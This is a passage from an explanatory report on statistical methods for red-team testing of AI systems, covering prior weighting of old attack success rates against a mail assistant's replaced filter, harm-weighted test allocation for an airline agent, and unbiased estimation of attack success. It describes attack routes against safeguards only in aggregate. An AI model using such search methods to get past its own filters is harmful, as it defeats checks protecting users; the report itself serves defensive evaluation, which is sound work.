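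The mail assistant's team would face the same problem whenever the developers replaced the filter. The study's formula for starting values uses old results but limits their weight. An attack with an old success rate p starts from Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1), so the old record counts for only five tests. An attack that used to work 60% of the time starts from Beta(4, 3), and five failures against the new filter cut its estimated success rate from 0.57 to 0.33. If the old record counted for 100 tests, the same five failures would cut the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.57.

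### Spreading tests over kinds of failure

Other 2026 studies allocate tests among kinds of task rather than attacks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, used 824 recorded runs of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. They scored each task from 1 to 5 for the harm a failure would do, with 5 for irreversible actions, and replayed the records to see what different policies would have found. The results, as a percentage of the highest possible total of harm-weighted failures, include:

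| Tests | Equal spread | Harm score × observed failure rate | Thompson sampling with task features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 82% | 86% |
| 100 | 26% | 81% | 80% |
| 300 | 37% | 83% | 90% |
| 700 | 81% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the gain at small budgets comes from concentrating on harmful tasks that have already failed, which a team could do with a spreadsheet. The count also favors concentration because a second failure on the same task counts as much as the first, so a team that wants to find different weaknesses would gain less.

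For that purpose, deliberately spreading the tests can work better. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 benchmark questions by which of 17 language models failed on them, then used a few questions from each group to rank the weaknesses of an eighteenth model. The ranking was scored with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 50 questions, spreading them over the groups gave a tau of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for choosing them at random. With 500 questions, the figures were 0.82 and 0.80. Both studies suggest that careful allocation matters most when the budget is small.

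### Keeping a random sample for estimation

Tests aimed at finding failures give a biased estimate of how common failures are. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use Thompson sampling to choose among categories of risk, and they state that the failure rates they discover are not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment.

Weighting the results by the operational profile, as described earlier, corrects for over-testing the weakest classes of input, but two other errors remain. One makes abandoned routes look too safe. Suppose a route works half the time. The team tries it twice, drops it if both attempts fail, and otherwise runs eight more tests. Its estimated success rate will average 0.40 instead of 0.50, because the team stops testing after an unlucky start and never corrects the low estimate.

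The other error overstates the success rate of the route that did best in testing. If 30 routes each have a true success rate of 2% and the team tests each one 50 times, there is a 91% chance that at least one route will succeed three or more times, for a measured rate of at least 6%. To estimate the best route's rate fairly, the team has to test it again on fresh documents and ignore the results that led to its selection.

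To estimate the average hazard, the team needs a sample that the search cannot influence. Before the search begins, the team can draw documents at random from the operational profile, set the number of tests for each component and mark these tests in the records. It can use the results of these tests to guide the search, but it should never include search results in the estimate. The developers should also keep the sampled documents out of any retraining, and the team needs a new sample after each repair.

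With 2,000 units, the team might keep the 300 for unlisted failures, use 1,000 for the random sample and spend 700 on finding and retesting the best routes. The standard error of the average hazard would rise from 0.000096 to about 0.000125. This is a modest loss of precision, given that the best route in this example succeeds about 100 times as often as the average.
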